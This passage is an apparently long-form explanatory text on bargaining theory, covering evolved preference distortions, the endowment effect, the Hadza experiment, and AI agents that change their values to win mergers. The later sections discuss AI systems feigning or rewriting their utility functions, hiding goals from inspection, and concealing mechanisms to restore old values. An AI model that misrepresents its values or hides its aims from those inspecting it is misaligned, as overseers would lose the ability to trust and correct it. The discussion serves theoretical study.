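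When the same model learned to play both roles against itself, the pair reached fewer deals and lost up to 14 percent of the available gains. As with Segendorff's delegates, there was less to share when both representatives were tougher.

The training rewarded neither lying nor honesty, so a user who cares about both profit and honesty would be sending a delegate with different preferences, perhaps without meaning to. It's less clear that the lies produced the profits. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' example of joint training, the messages remained bland, but the trained model's price offers went past the other side's limit. They trained only one base model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the models didn't remember earlier negotiations, so they could never learn to distrust an opponent.

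## Preferences that spread because they bargain well

Preferences that win good deals may spread even without a principal choosing them for a delegate, if people who get better deals have more children or more imitators. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. As Torsell explains in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, people in this approach act on their own utility functions, but the material payoffs from their actions determine how fast each type of person spreads.

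For example, suppose people meet at random in pairs to divide one unit of a good, can see each other's utility functions, and reach the Nash solution. Ninety percent have square-root utility and 10 percent are risk neutral. A risk-averse person gets half with a risk-averse partner and a third with a risk-neutral one, or 0.48 on average. A risk-neutral person gets two thirds with a risk-averse partner and half with a risk-neutral one, or 0.65 on average. If each type grows in proportion to its average share, the risk-neutral group rises to 13 percent in the next generation and eventually takes over. Everyone then gets half, as they did when everyone was risk averse. This is the same outcome as if everyone had pretended to be risk neutral, although no one has misrepresented their preferences.

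### Overvaluing what one owns

People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of the students in a classroom, and the owners valued the mugs about twice as highly as the other students did. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler argue in *Learning to Like What You Have* (2003) that this attachment survives because it improves people's terms in barter.

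In their model, some people own one unit of good X and others own one unit of good Y. An X-owner meets a random Y-owner, and they trade. Everyone's fitness depends in the same way on how much of each good they consume, and a mixture is better than a lot of one good. An owner's utility is

fitness + e × (amount kept of the good they started with),

where e measures the attachment. The pair reaches the Nash solution for these utilities, and the disagreement point is that each keeps what they have.

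A positive attachment e makes keeping one's own good more attractive, so the partner must offer more, just as a party that valued the $9 disagreement payment more highly got more lottery tickets. But it also makes the owner keep too much of one good, which lowers fitness. Huck and colleagues prove that the benefit outweighs the harm when e is small. Whatever the partner's attachment, fitness rises with e as long as e is zero or negative, so some positive attachment always does better than none.

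The proof requires that extra consumption adds less and less to fitness, that having more of one good never makes the other less valuable, and that the first small amount of a missing good is extremely valuable. These conditions hold, for example, if fitness is √x + √y. With this function, each person's fitness without trade is 1.

- If neither person is attached to their good, they swap half a unit for half a unit, and each has a fitness of 1.414.
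- If only the X-owner is attached, with e = 0.2, the X-owner keeps 60 percent of X and gets 47 percent of Y. The X-owner's fitness rises to 1.461 and the Y-owner's falls to 1.359.
- If both have e = 0.2, each keeps about 63 percent of their own good and has a fitness of 1.401.
- If both have an e of about 0.63, neither would do better with a stronger or weaker attachment. Each gives up only 18 percent of their good and has a fitness of 1.329, so they lose about a fifth of the gains from trade.

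Huck and colleagues show that, in the general model, negative attachments die out, a population without any attachment is unstable, and some people with positive attachments always remain. These results hold for any process, including imitation, in which types with higher average fitness grow faster. They couldn't prove that the population always settles on a single level of attachment.

People could get the same deals by exaggerating their attachment to what they own. But they also show the endowment effect in markets where exaggerating gains them nothing, which Huck and colleagues take as evidence that the attachment is real.

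The model gives each trader only one possible partner. Huck and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that early barter took place mainly between tribes, often over long distances, so traders had little choice of partner. Where people can easily find another partner, an owner who asks for too much may lose the trade.

### Why small distortions pay

The argument extends beyond barter. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) consider games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and there is an equilibrium away from the edges of that range. They prove that in almost every such game, for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some degree of distortion raises that player's material payoff against an undistorted opponent. Selection therefore can't produce a population of players who simply maximize their material payoffs.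 The theorem also implies that in almost every such game, a player can gain by sending a delegate with different preferences.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) shows why with an example of two people who fish in the same lake. Someone who fishes with effort x while the other's effort is y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². If both want to earn as much as possible, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. Suppose one of them is a little too keen and fishes with an effort of 4.1. If the other kept to 4, the keen fisher would earn only about 0.01 less, because earnings barely change near the best effort. But the other person now does best to cut back to 3.975, so the keen fisher earns 16.04.

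A small distortion therefore does almost no direct harm, while the opponent's reaction to it has a larger effect. That reaction may help or hurt, so the theorem doesn't determine which distortion will spread.

Spite spreads in the lake. Alger considers people who care half as much about lowering the other person's earnings as about raising their own. Such a person earns 16.02 against an ordinary fisher, who earns about 15, but if everyone is this spiteful, everyone earns 14.8. Altruism would spread if one person's effort helped the other instead. If the sign in front of y/2 is a plus, a formula that Possajennikov published in 2000 implies that people end up giving the other's earnings a third of the weight they give their own. Each then earns 46.9, compared with 44.4 if both were selfish.

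In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out two weaknesses in such models. The models leave out people who commit to a fixed action whatever the other person wants, and such people can do as well as those with distorted preferences. The models also consider only a few kinds of preferences. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that if every kind of preference can arise, a wasteful population isn't stable. Newcomers can act like the existing population when they meet its members and cooperate fully when they meet each other. In the barter example, they would have a fitness of 1.329 with the existing population and 1.414 among themselves.

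DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that such two-faced behavior is complicated, and that complexity carries a penalty. In their model, this penalty favors a simple fixed action when people play only one game. But people who face many different games need a separate action for each, and if the penalty for that is large enough, consistently acting on spiteful or altruistic preferences can win again.

### Tough bargainers lose some deals

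In Huck and colleagues' model, the parties always reach an agreement. When parties don't know each other's valuations, toughness can also prevent deals. Heifetz and Segev (2004) find in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* that, in this setting, the population ends up moderately tough for an important class of bargaining procedures.

Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, apply this result to the earlier example of a buyer and a seller who have private values between $0 and $100 and shade their bids. Suppose a tough seller comes to feel that the object is worth $10 more to her than it really is, and a tough buyer that it is worth $10 less. Each can see how tough the other is, but not the other's exact value. Judged by their real values, their average gains per meeting are:

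| Who is tough | Gap in values needed for a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25.00 | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Only the seller | $32.50 | $7.40 | $5.13 |
| Both | $40.00 | $5.40 | $5.40 |

Some toughness helps each side whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are tough than when neither is. Too much toughness hurts even the person who has it. Against a buyer who is $10 tough, a seller who is $30 tough gains only $4.56 on average, less than the $5.13 she would get with no toughness, because she loses so many sales. In this example, selection leads to a toughness of exactly $10 on each side.

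Toughness spreads in this model only if a party's average gain per sale is less than a third of the range of possible values. Here the average gain is $25, and a third of the range is about $33. If the average gain were above that third, a tougher party would lose more from missed sales than it gained from better prices.

Evolving toughness also changes which policies work best. A subsidy for each sale can make up for the deals that fail because buyers and sellers shade their bids. If nobody were tough, the best subsidy would be about $17 for each side, paid for by a tax on everyone. But a subsidy makes toughness more profitable, so toughness rises from $10 to about $17, and the best subsidy rises to $33. These figures assume the policy should maximize people's real gains. If it should maximize the gains they feel while bargaining, the best subsidy is under $6.

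Failed talks do more harm when the alternative is a fight. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, let preferences about conflict evolve in a standard model of bargaining between adversaries. They find that irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict, and that the evolved biases inevitably lead to conflict.

Suppose two countries can split a territory equally, while a war would leave each with the equivalent of 30 percent of it. A country that refuses anything below 55 percent gains 5 points over an equal split if its rival recognizes this and concedes 55 percent. If the rival offers half anyway, they go to war and the country loses 20 points. Refusing therefore benefits the country on average only if the rival recognizes its position more than 80 percent of the time.

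War can also be more attractive when there are few countries. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) finds that in small groups, evolution favors preferences that make countries reject some peaceful settlements they would accept out of ordinary self-interest. This happens because a country in a small group can get ahead by hurting a rival. If one of three countries loses 1 in a war and its opponent loses 3, the average loss of the other two is 1.5, so the first country is worse off but has gained relative to them. In a large population, the damage to one rival would hardly change the average.

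### When others can't see one's preferences

All of these benefits come from the other side's reaction. Suppose the Y-owner in the barter example can't tell how attached the X-owner is. The Y-owner's offers then depend on how attached X-owners usually are, so an unusually attached X-owner gets no better offers and turns down trades that would have improved their fitness. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel report that several studies have concluded that people who maximize their material payoffs are evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely hidden.

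The models in this section therefore depend on what people can see:

- Huck and colleagues assume that traders recognize each other's attachments. They regard this as a shortcut for a longer process in which traders learn how to deal with each other, and expect similar results if people see only rough signs.
- Heifetz and Segev assume that bargainers see each other's toughness.
- Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel assume in their general theorem that players see each other's preferences exactly. They also work out an example in which players see them with a limited error, and distortions still survive.

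Visibility also matters in other bargaining games. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that in the ultimatum game, selection eliminates responders committed to rejecting low offers if proposers can't directly observe this commitment. In a two-stage game where both sides make demands, tough behavior survives, and the parties may waste almost all of the gains. Torsell describes a 2023 model by Kim and Lee in which a dislike of unequal divisions spreads if people know their partner's type, but may not if they are uncertain about it.

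Repeated dealings can partly substitute for direct observation, as they did for the learning programs in the previous section. In Torsell's model, pairs bargain many times, and each person learns from the partner's past demands. People who dislike inequality then replace selfish ones.

Visible preferences also have to be hard to fake. If anyone could look attached to their goods, people would ignore the signs, and real attachment would no longer bring better terms. Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can serve as commitments because people can't always convincingly display feelings they don't have. DiGiovanni and colleagues caution that people often have reasons to send false signals, so it is a substantial assumption that others can see a person's real preferences.

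### The Hadza experiment

If bargaining among our ancestors had given everyone an inborn endowment effect, people who live much as those ancestors did should show it. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues tested this in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014) with 91 adults among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Each person received one of two similar packs of biscuits, chosen at random, and could swap it for the other. They then had the same option with two lighters. People who aren't attached to what they have should swap about half the time.

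In the isolated camps, people swapped 53 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. In the camps near the village of Mangola, where tourists often visit and buy bows and arrows, they swapped only 25 percent of the time. Apicella and colleagues think migration is unlikely to explain the difference, since only 4 percent of the social ties they examined connected camps on opposite sides of the lake. The gap was similar for both kinds of goods, and whether or not people held the item before deciding.

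This is strong evidence against a fixed, inborn bias that appears in everyone. It also suggests that the bias can appear quickly. Between 1995 and 2010, high-season tourist traffic in the Mangola area rose from about one car a week to 10 to 20, and 15 years is far too short for genetic change.

The Hadza evidence is weaker against the bargaining explanation itself, which works through imitation as well as genes. The isolated Hadza share food almost equally and own little more than they can carry. Anyone with two knives soon has to give one away, so people have few trades in which being attached to their belongings could help them. The Hadza near Mangola sell things, so attachment could bring them better prices. But Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether trade made the difference, because the Hadza near Mangola also saw new goods, worked for pay and watched how Westerners behave.

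Other findings are hard to fit into a single explanation. Young American children and some captive primates show the endowment effect, although the primate results are mixed and researchers had trained some of the animals to trade. John List found in 2003 that very experienced traders of sports cards don't show it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that trading rewards attachment. This is perhaps because card traders can easily find other partners, so clinging to a card loses them sales. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick suggest instead that the effect arises because people dislike trading at what seems a bad price, which they can feel only once they have some idea of prices. This would also fit the absence of the effect among the isolated Hadza, who have little experience of markets.

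People in the Hadza experiment were offered a fixed swap and could not negotiate. The experiment therefore doesn't test Huck and colleagues' central claim that people who are more attached to their belongings get better terms when they bargain.

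## Subagents and successors that change their values to win a merger

Unlike the agents in the evolutionary models, an agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement can choose its own preferences. It may gain most by doing so just before a merger, in which several agents combine into one and bargain over its goals. The merging agents could be two countries that build one machine to act for both, two AI systems that pool their resources, or subagents, the parts of a single agent that want different things.

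*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a machine that two countries build together. A machine that serves one country and ignores the other is Pareto efficient, but the countries would be unlikely to agree to build it, so they have to bargain over how much each one's goals count. The paper leaves open whether they would have reason to report their utilities and beliefs honestly. Beliefs matter because players who disagree about the future do best by betting their influence on their predictions. Suppose two players start with equal weight, and one gives rain a 90 percent chance while the other gives it 50 percent. After a wet day their weights are 9 to 5, and after a dry day 1 to 5. A player might also misstate its beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions will affect it.

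### The case against averaging

A theorem by John Harsanyi gives the standard account of what a merged agent should want. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the merged agent and its members all maximize expected utility, the merged agent must maximize a weighted average of the members' utilities. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, argued in 2025 that self-interested members couldn't build such an agent, because the usual way to learn the members' utilities is to ask them, and they can lie.

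Maximizing an average of utilities is easier to exploit than maximizing Nash's product. Suppose two parties with square-root utility share one unit, and party 1 gets x. Maximizing the sum √x + √(1 − x) gives each party half, but if party 1 claims that its utility is 2√x, it gets 80 percent. This lie has no effect under Nash's rule, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change which split maximizes the product. The parties could prevent the lie by rescaling every utility function so that the whole unit is worth 1, but party 1 could still claim to be risk neutral. It would then get 3/4, the share that maximizes x + √(1 − x), while the same claim would get it only 2/3 under Nash's rule.

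If both claim to be risk neutral, every division has the same sum of utilities. Ngo's main example is this case, where Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. With equal weights it is indifferent, so the smallest bribe could move all the cake from one to the other. They could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would then have every reason to back out.

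One critic replied that people who really are risk neutral should like such an arrangement. Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 units of resources. A cake will cost 1 unit for one of them and 2 for the other, and each is equally likely to have the lower cost. If they split the resources equally, each expects 4.5 cakes. If they spend everything on whoever has the lower cost, each expects 6. Ngo agreed but said the arrangement would fail in practice. Each would have a reason to lie about costs, and whoever learned that they would never get any cake would want to leave. An ally of Alice could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her.

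### Merging into a procedure

Ngo proposes that the agents instead merge into a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly. Each could be in charge of one type of decision, or they could choose the decider at random or vote between two options. Such procedures also cover problems that nobody foresaw during the bargaining, whereas a full list of what to do in every situation would be efficient but impossible to write.

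As Gibbard's theorems imply, few procedures make honesty the best choice in every case, and Ngo's favorite example isn't quite one of them. When one party cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the chooser has no reason to lie, but the cutter may. In the two-good example, party 1 values good A at 0.8 and good B at 0.2, and party 2 has the opposite values. If party 1 cuts honestly, it makes two piles that it values equally and gets 0.5, even if it knows nothing about party 2. If it knows party 2's values, it can instead put all of A and just under 37.5 percent of B in one pile. Party 2 slightly prefers the other pile, so party 1 gets almost 0.875.

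Ngo suggests settling disagreements about values by random ballot, also called random dictatorship, after which subagents can trade votes. In the earlier holiday example, X values the mountains at 10, the lake at 6 and the beach at 1, and Y values them at 1, 6 and 10. A random ballot between the mountains and the beach is worth 5.5 to each, so both gain by switching their votes to the lake. But Ngo concedes that this trading rewards extreme positions. If Y claims to value the lake at only a little over 5, it appears to need almost a 10 percent chance of the beach to agree to switch. X would still accept, since it gets slightly more than 5.5, and Y's true utility rises from 6 to nearly 6.4.

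The subagents must also choose the procedure, and Ngo suggests using a bargaining solution such as Nash's. This brings back the original incentive to lie. Suppose two subagents bargain over how often each gets to decide, where always deciding is worth 1 and never deciding is worth 0. If staying separate is worth 0.2 to each, Nash's rule lets each decide half the time. If one subagent claims that staying separate is worth 0.4 to it, it gets to decide 60 percent of the time. Honest procedures can still help, because the subagents would then lie only when they set up the merger, not at every later decision.

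Another critic objected that rational agents should always find a merger on the Pareto frontier, and that nearly every such merger produces an agent with a single utility function. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If the spouses each make some of the decisions without talking to each other, some of their choices will clash, which is inefficient. It would be efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving full weight to the other's wishes, but the other would have to trust that spouse to keep doing so. People and countries accept some inefficiency to keep some power of their own.

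### Why readable minds may not be enough

Trust would be less of a problem if agents could inspect each other. In one proposal, credited to Tim Freeman in the discussion, agents A and B jointly monitor the construction of a replacement for A, so both can see what code it runs. A then transfers all its resources to the replacement and shuts down. If the code contains an explicit utility function, the parties can merge using utility functions that nobody has faked.

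Ngo's reply was that an agent could change what the inspection finds. Suppose A says that it should get more cake because it becomes very angry without it. This may start as a lie. But A can then use the monitored process to become an agent that really does get angry, and the process will appear to prove that it was this agent all along. The argument has five premises:

1. The terms of the merger depend on the utility functions that the parties have when they merge.
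2. Some utility functions bring better terms than others.
3. An agent can change its utility function, or build a successor with a different one, before the inspection.
4. It judges that change by the utility function it has when it decides.
5. The better terms are worth more to it than whatever it loses because its future self, or its successor, has different values.

It follows that the agent gains by changing, however good the inspection is.

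The first two premises are true of Nash's rule and, given a wide enough range of possible preferences, of any efficient rule that isn't a dictatorship. The third is less certain. Ngo points out that a neural network may contain no utility function that anyone can read. If so, the monitored process can't determine what the agent wants. Such an agent may also find it hard to edit its own values precisely. But an agent whose values are clear enough for others to inspect can probably rewrite them easily too, so better inspection methods could make the third premise more plausible.

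The fourth premise looks paradoxical, because an agent that changes its values seems to work against them. If different behavior would serve its current values better, it could seemingly adopt that behavior and keep the values. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might still have reason to change its values, because others may react to the values themselves. If a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything you care about unless your values change, then changing them is the best thing you can do by your present values.

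Miller and colleagues give three conditions that account for most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function: it expects the change to lead to a better outcome by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent so powerful that nobody else matters to it would keep its values. The strong orthogonality thesis holds that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues think that bargaining among powerful agents undermines this thesis, since an agent's final goals would depend on how well it can work out which values would benefit it.

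In one bargaining example, two agents must split $100 or get nothing. If one changes so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both change in this way, neither gets anything. The change therefore helps an agent only if the other is unlikely to have made it too. Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally with each other and accept $20 from a changed one. If the chance of meeting a changed agent is p, a changed agent gets 80(1 − p) dollars on average and an ordinary one gets 50 − 30p. These are equal at p = 0.6, where both kinds of agent average $32, compared with $50 if none had changed.

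A party can also refuse to reward such demands. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell 2022) proposes that each side accept a fair split for certain and an unfair one with a lower probability, chosen so that the other side can't gain by being unfair. If $50 is fair, a party facing an $80 demand accepts it slightly less than five eighths of the time. The demand then earns slightly less than $50 on average, so an agent that foresees this has no reason to change its values in order to make it. The drawback is that both sides sometimes get nothing.

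This defense works only if the parties know what is fair. In the comments on Udell's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether someone could exploit the policy by choosing a utility function that makes a lopsided deal look acceptable. Tom Shlomi answered that any bargaining solution that ends up on the Pareto frontier can be exploited by lying about utilities. In the one-unit example, a party with square-root utility that becomes risk neutral asks for half, which is what Nash's rule recommends for two risk-neutral parties. The offer looks fair to its opponent, who accepts it every time.

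### The price of really changing

The fifth premise is that the benefits of the change outweigh its drawbacks, which depends on what the agent does afterward. Party 1 again has utility √x and faces a risk-neutral opponent. Under that original utility function, the third of the unit it gets from honest bargaining is worth 0.577, and the half it gets by becoming risk neutral is worth 0.707.

Suppose the agent is then offered a fair coin toss in which it stakes its half unit and receives 1.02 units if it wins and nothing if it loses. The expected payoff is 0.51 units, so the agent, now risk neutral, accepts. By its original utility function, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √1.02, or about 0.505, which is less than the √(1/3), or about 0.577, it would have had by bargaining honestly and keeping its third. An agent that had only pretended to be risk neutral would have declined the toss and kept its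 half unit, worth about 0.707.

The agent may never meet such an offer. If it expects at most one, the change is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting it is below about 64 percent. But a risk-neutral agent will keep accepting these offers. If it stakes everything on the same terms five times in a row, it ends up with 0.55 units on average, but it has only a 1 in 32 chance of winning every time and is otherwise left with nothing. Under its original utility function, its expected utility is 0.13.

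In a complete merger, a party may make no later choices of its own, so pretending to have different values can hurt it as much as actually adopting them. Suppose two parties with square-root utility merge, and their joint output is equally likely to be 0.35 or 1.65 units. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives each half of the output, for an expected utility of 0.663. If party 1 appears risk neutral, the rule makes it insure party 2, who gets a third of a unit in either case. Party 1 gets the rest, which averages two thirds of a unit but is only 0.017 units in the bad case. By its original utility function, this has an expected utility of 0.638, so it would have done better to be honest. The loss is the same whether party 1 pretended or really changed, because the merged agent carries out the same agreement.

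Changing what an agent wants can harm it more than changing its attitude to risk. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AGI that cares only about paperclips forms an alliance with one that cares only about thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, both change their values to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a third, powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. The extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips under their new values, so they agree. The first AGI now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, although each change looked like an improvement at the time.

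An agent that starts valuing thumbtacks to win a merger with a thumbtack maximizer could protect itself with a rule against any later change that its original values would count as a loss. But the rule would make the merger harder to win, because the maximizer has less reason to trust a partner whose original values still control how it can change, or whose new concern for thumbtacks would be easy to erase.

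Pretending avoids these drawbacks, so Miller and colleagues expect agents to prefer it when they can get away with it. An intermediate option is to change for real but hide a mechanism that later restores the old values. In the one-unit example, this would get party 1 half of the unit, then make it cautious again before it could gamble that half away. However, the changed agent wouldn't want its old values back, so it would search itself for such a mechanism, and the effort of searching would reduce the benefit of changing. Other parties would also suspect a hidden mechanism and offer the agent worse terms.

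Some agents might change their values just so they can merge. Ngo compares this with companies, which can merge fairly easily because they have a roughly explicit goal, shareholder value. Spain could unite through a royal marriage because the monarchs' interests stood in for those of their countries. One participant in the discussion worried that humans, or AI systems acting for them, would simplify their goals before they understood what they wanted, in order to join a winning coalition or defend themselves against one. Ngo answered that few agents alive at any time want simpler goals, which gives them a reason to agree not to compete in this way. Keeping such an agreement is a bargaining problem of the same kind, since each agent would gain by simplifying first.

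### Bargaining with the original values

If a party can get better terms by changing its values, the other side can ignore the change. Shlomi suggests bargaining with a successor as though it had its creator's utility function, and with an agent that has modified itself as though it had its original one. In the one-unit example, a party that has become risk neutral would then still get a third, and the change would leave it exposed to bad gambles.

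The other side can deter such changes without catching every one. Suppose that the party has an even chance of facing the coin toss above, on whatever share it has, and that it gets a third if caught changing its values. Becoming risk neutral is then worth 0.606 if nobody notices and 0.495 if somebody does, compared with 0.577 for honesty. A 26 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the change. Feigning risk neutrality has no such downside, so deterring it takes a penalty as well as a risk of detection. The remedy is therefore more effective against real changes than against lies, if the other side can find out what the original values were.

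That requires a record that starts before the agent had any reason to change. Kokotajlo said he worried most about cases in which everybody could read everybody else's whole history. He imagined a French and a Russian AGI that could each see logs of the other's thoughts, through every round of modification and every predecessor. Shlomi agreed that bargaining could go well in such a world if the agents tried to bargain well.

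With less complete records, each side has to infer the other's original values. A participant in the discussion of Ngo's argument thought a superintelligent AI could probably do this from its historical knowledge, simulations and how the other AI's developers had trained it. Ngo doubted it. When two agents are equally capable, one can put as much intelligence into hiding its goals as the other puts into detecting them, and both skills improve together. An observer could look at how the agent behaved when it was less capable, but if it behaved differently then, it may have sincerely changed or only become better at hiding its aims. People face the same difficulty with each other.

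Somebody else in the discussion proposed that AIs might develop a way to inspect each other's internals, provided both allow it. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes chose not to catch each other's spies, because after a false alarm a spy could report that no attack was under way. Mutual inspection would help expose feigned values, but it would help against real changes in values only if each side also disclosed its history. Agents may also find it hard to opt out. Miller and colleagues describe how silence becomes a signal when agents with good news can prove it. If agents with clean histories publish them, others will assume the worst about an agent that publishes nothing, even if it never kept logs.

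A complete record would still leave open how to treat sincere changes. Suppose that party 1 in the two-good example used to value A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, but now values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, as party 2 does. Nobody influenced it, and it had no bargain in mind. If the rule uses its original values, it gets all of A and none of B, which is now worth only 0.2 to it, while half of each good would be worth 0.5. The rule could instead use the original values only as a ceiling. The parties would bargain with their present values, but party 1 could not end up with more, by its original values, than it would have had without the change. Half of each good is worth 0.5 by those values, below the 0.8 it would have received originally, so the ceiling would allow an equal split. An agent that changed in order to win better terms would still gain nothing by its original values.

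The ceiling depends on whose values count as original. If a company trains an AI system to negotiate, the system's first values may already be the ones that bargain best. Going back one step to the company's values treats the system as an ordinary delegate. But the company may have hired its managers for their toughness, and its founders' values were shaped by their parents. People don't bargain with a grown child as though it had its parents' preferences, partly because parents rarely choose a child's character to win a negotiation. A rule that applied only to changes made for strategic reasons would fit this intuition better, but it would require evidence of motives as well as values. A fixed cutoff date would be simpler, though agents who expected it could change their values earlier.

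Shlomi regards uncertainty about how an agent's past self or other agents have modified its values as one of the main unsolved problems in bargaining. He also thinks a good solution for successors would probably work for ordinary lies. This is plausible for the ceiling, which depends only on what the original party would have received. If the original values were known, the ceiling would cap a liar's gain in the same way.

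### One part or five

A subagent can also improve its terms by changing how many parties it counts as. Scott Garrabrant's example is an agent with two desires, to save the world and to play video games. The first has two thirds of the power and the second one third, meaning that the agent maximizes

(good done)^(2/3) × (time spent playing)^(1/3).

The agent doesn't know which of five kinds of world it lives in. If it spends its whole unit of time saving the world, it does 1 unit of good in world 1, 2 units in world 2, and so on up to 5 in world 5. It has to decide in advance how to divide its time in each.

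If the desire to play is a single party that cares about the total time spent playing across the five worlds, the agent plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the others, producing 2 units of playing and 12 units of good. Garrabrant thinks this is unfair to the desire to play, because somebody who wants to play video games wants to play in the world they are actually in, and playing in some other possible world doesn't make up for it. He therefore replaces the one party with five, each of which cares only about playing in its own world and has a fifth of the original power.

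The agent now plays all the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, a third in world 3, a quarter in world 4 and a fifth in world 5. Play totals about 2.28 units, although the desire to play has no more power than before. The good done falls from 12 units to 10.

| How the desire to play bargains | Time spent playing | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 2 | 12 |
| Five parties, each with a fifth of the power | 2.28 | 10 |
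| Five parties, each with the full original power | 3.88 | 4.8 |

Garrabrant sees the split as correcting a mistake about what the person wants. But a subagent that cared only about total playing time would also gain from it, whether it claimed to be five parties or actually divided itself. Multiplying five utilities, each raised to a fifth of the original exponent, has the same effect as keeping one party whose utility is the geometric mean of its five playing times. That party would accept much less total play to avoid having none in some world. The split therefore amounts to a change in one subagent's preferences. If the subagent had actually divided itself, inspectors who found five separate desires would be correct.

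Splitting doesn't help every party. If the desire to save the world claimed to be five separate desires while the desire to play stayed whole, the agent would spend two thirds of its time in each world on saving it. The good done would fall from 12 units to 10, because much of the effort would go to worlds where it achieves little. The subagents would get the same result if they bargained separately in each world, with 10 units of good and only 1.67 of playing. Both would do better with a single bargain covering all five worlds. A merger that covers everything creates larger gains, but it also lets a subagent gain by splitting.

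The last row of the table assumes that each new party has as much power as the old one. A merger that gave every member equal power would make this mistake with any subagent that could copy itself, so the parties would have to agree on how much power each has before any of them copies itself. They can't use Nash's conditions to settle this, because those apply only once it is clear who the parties are.
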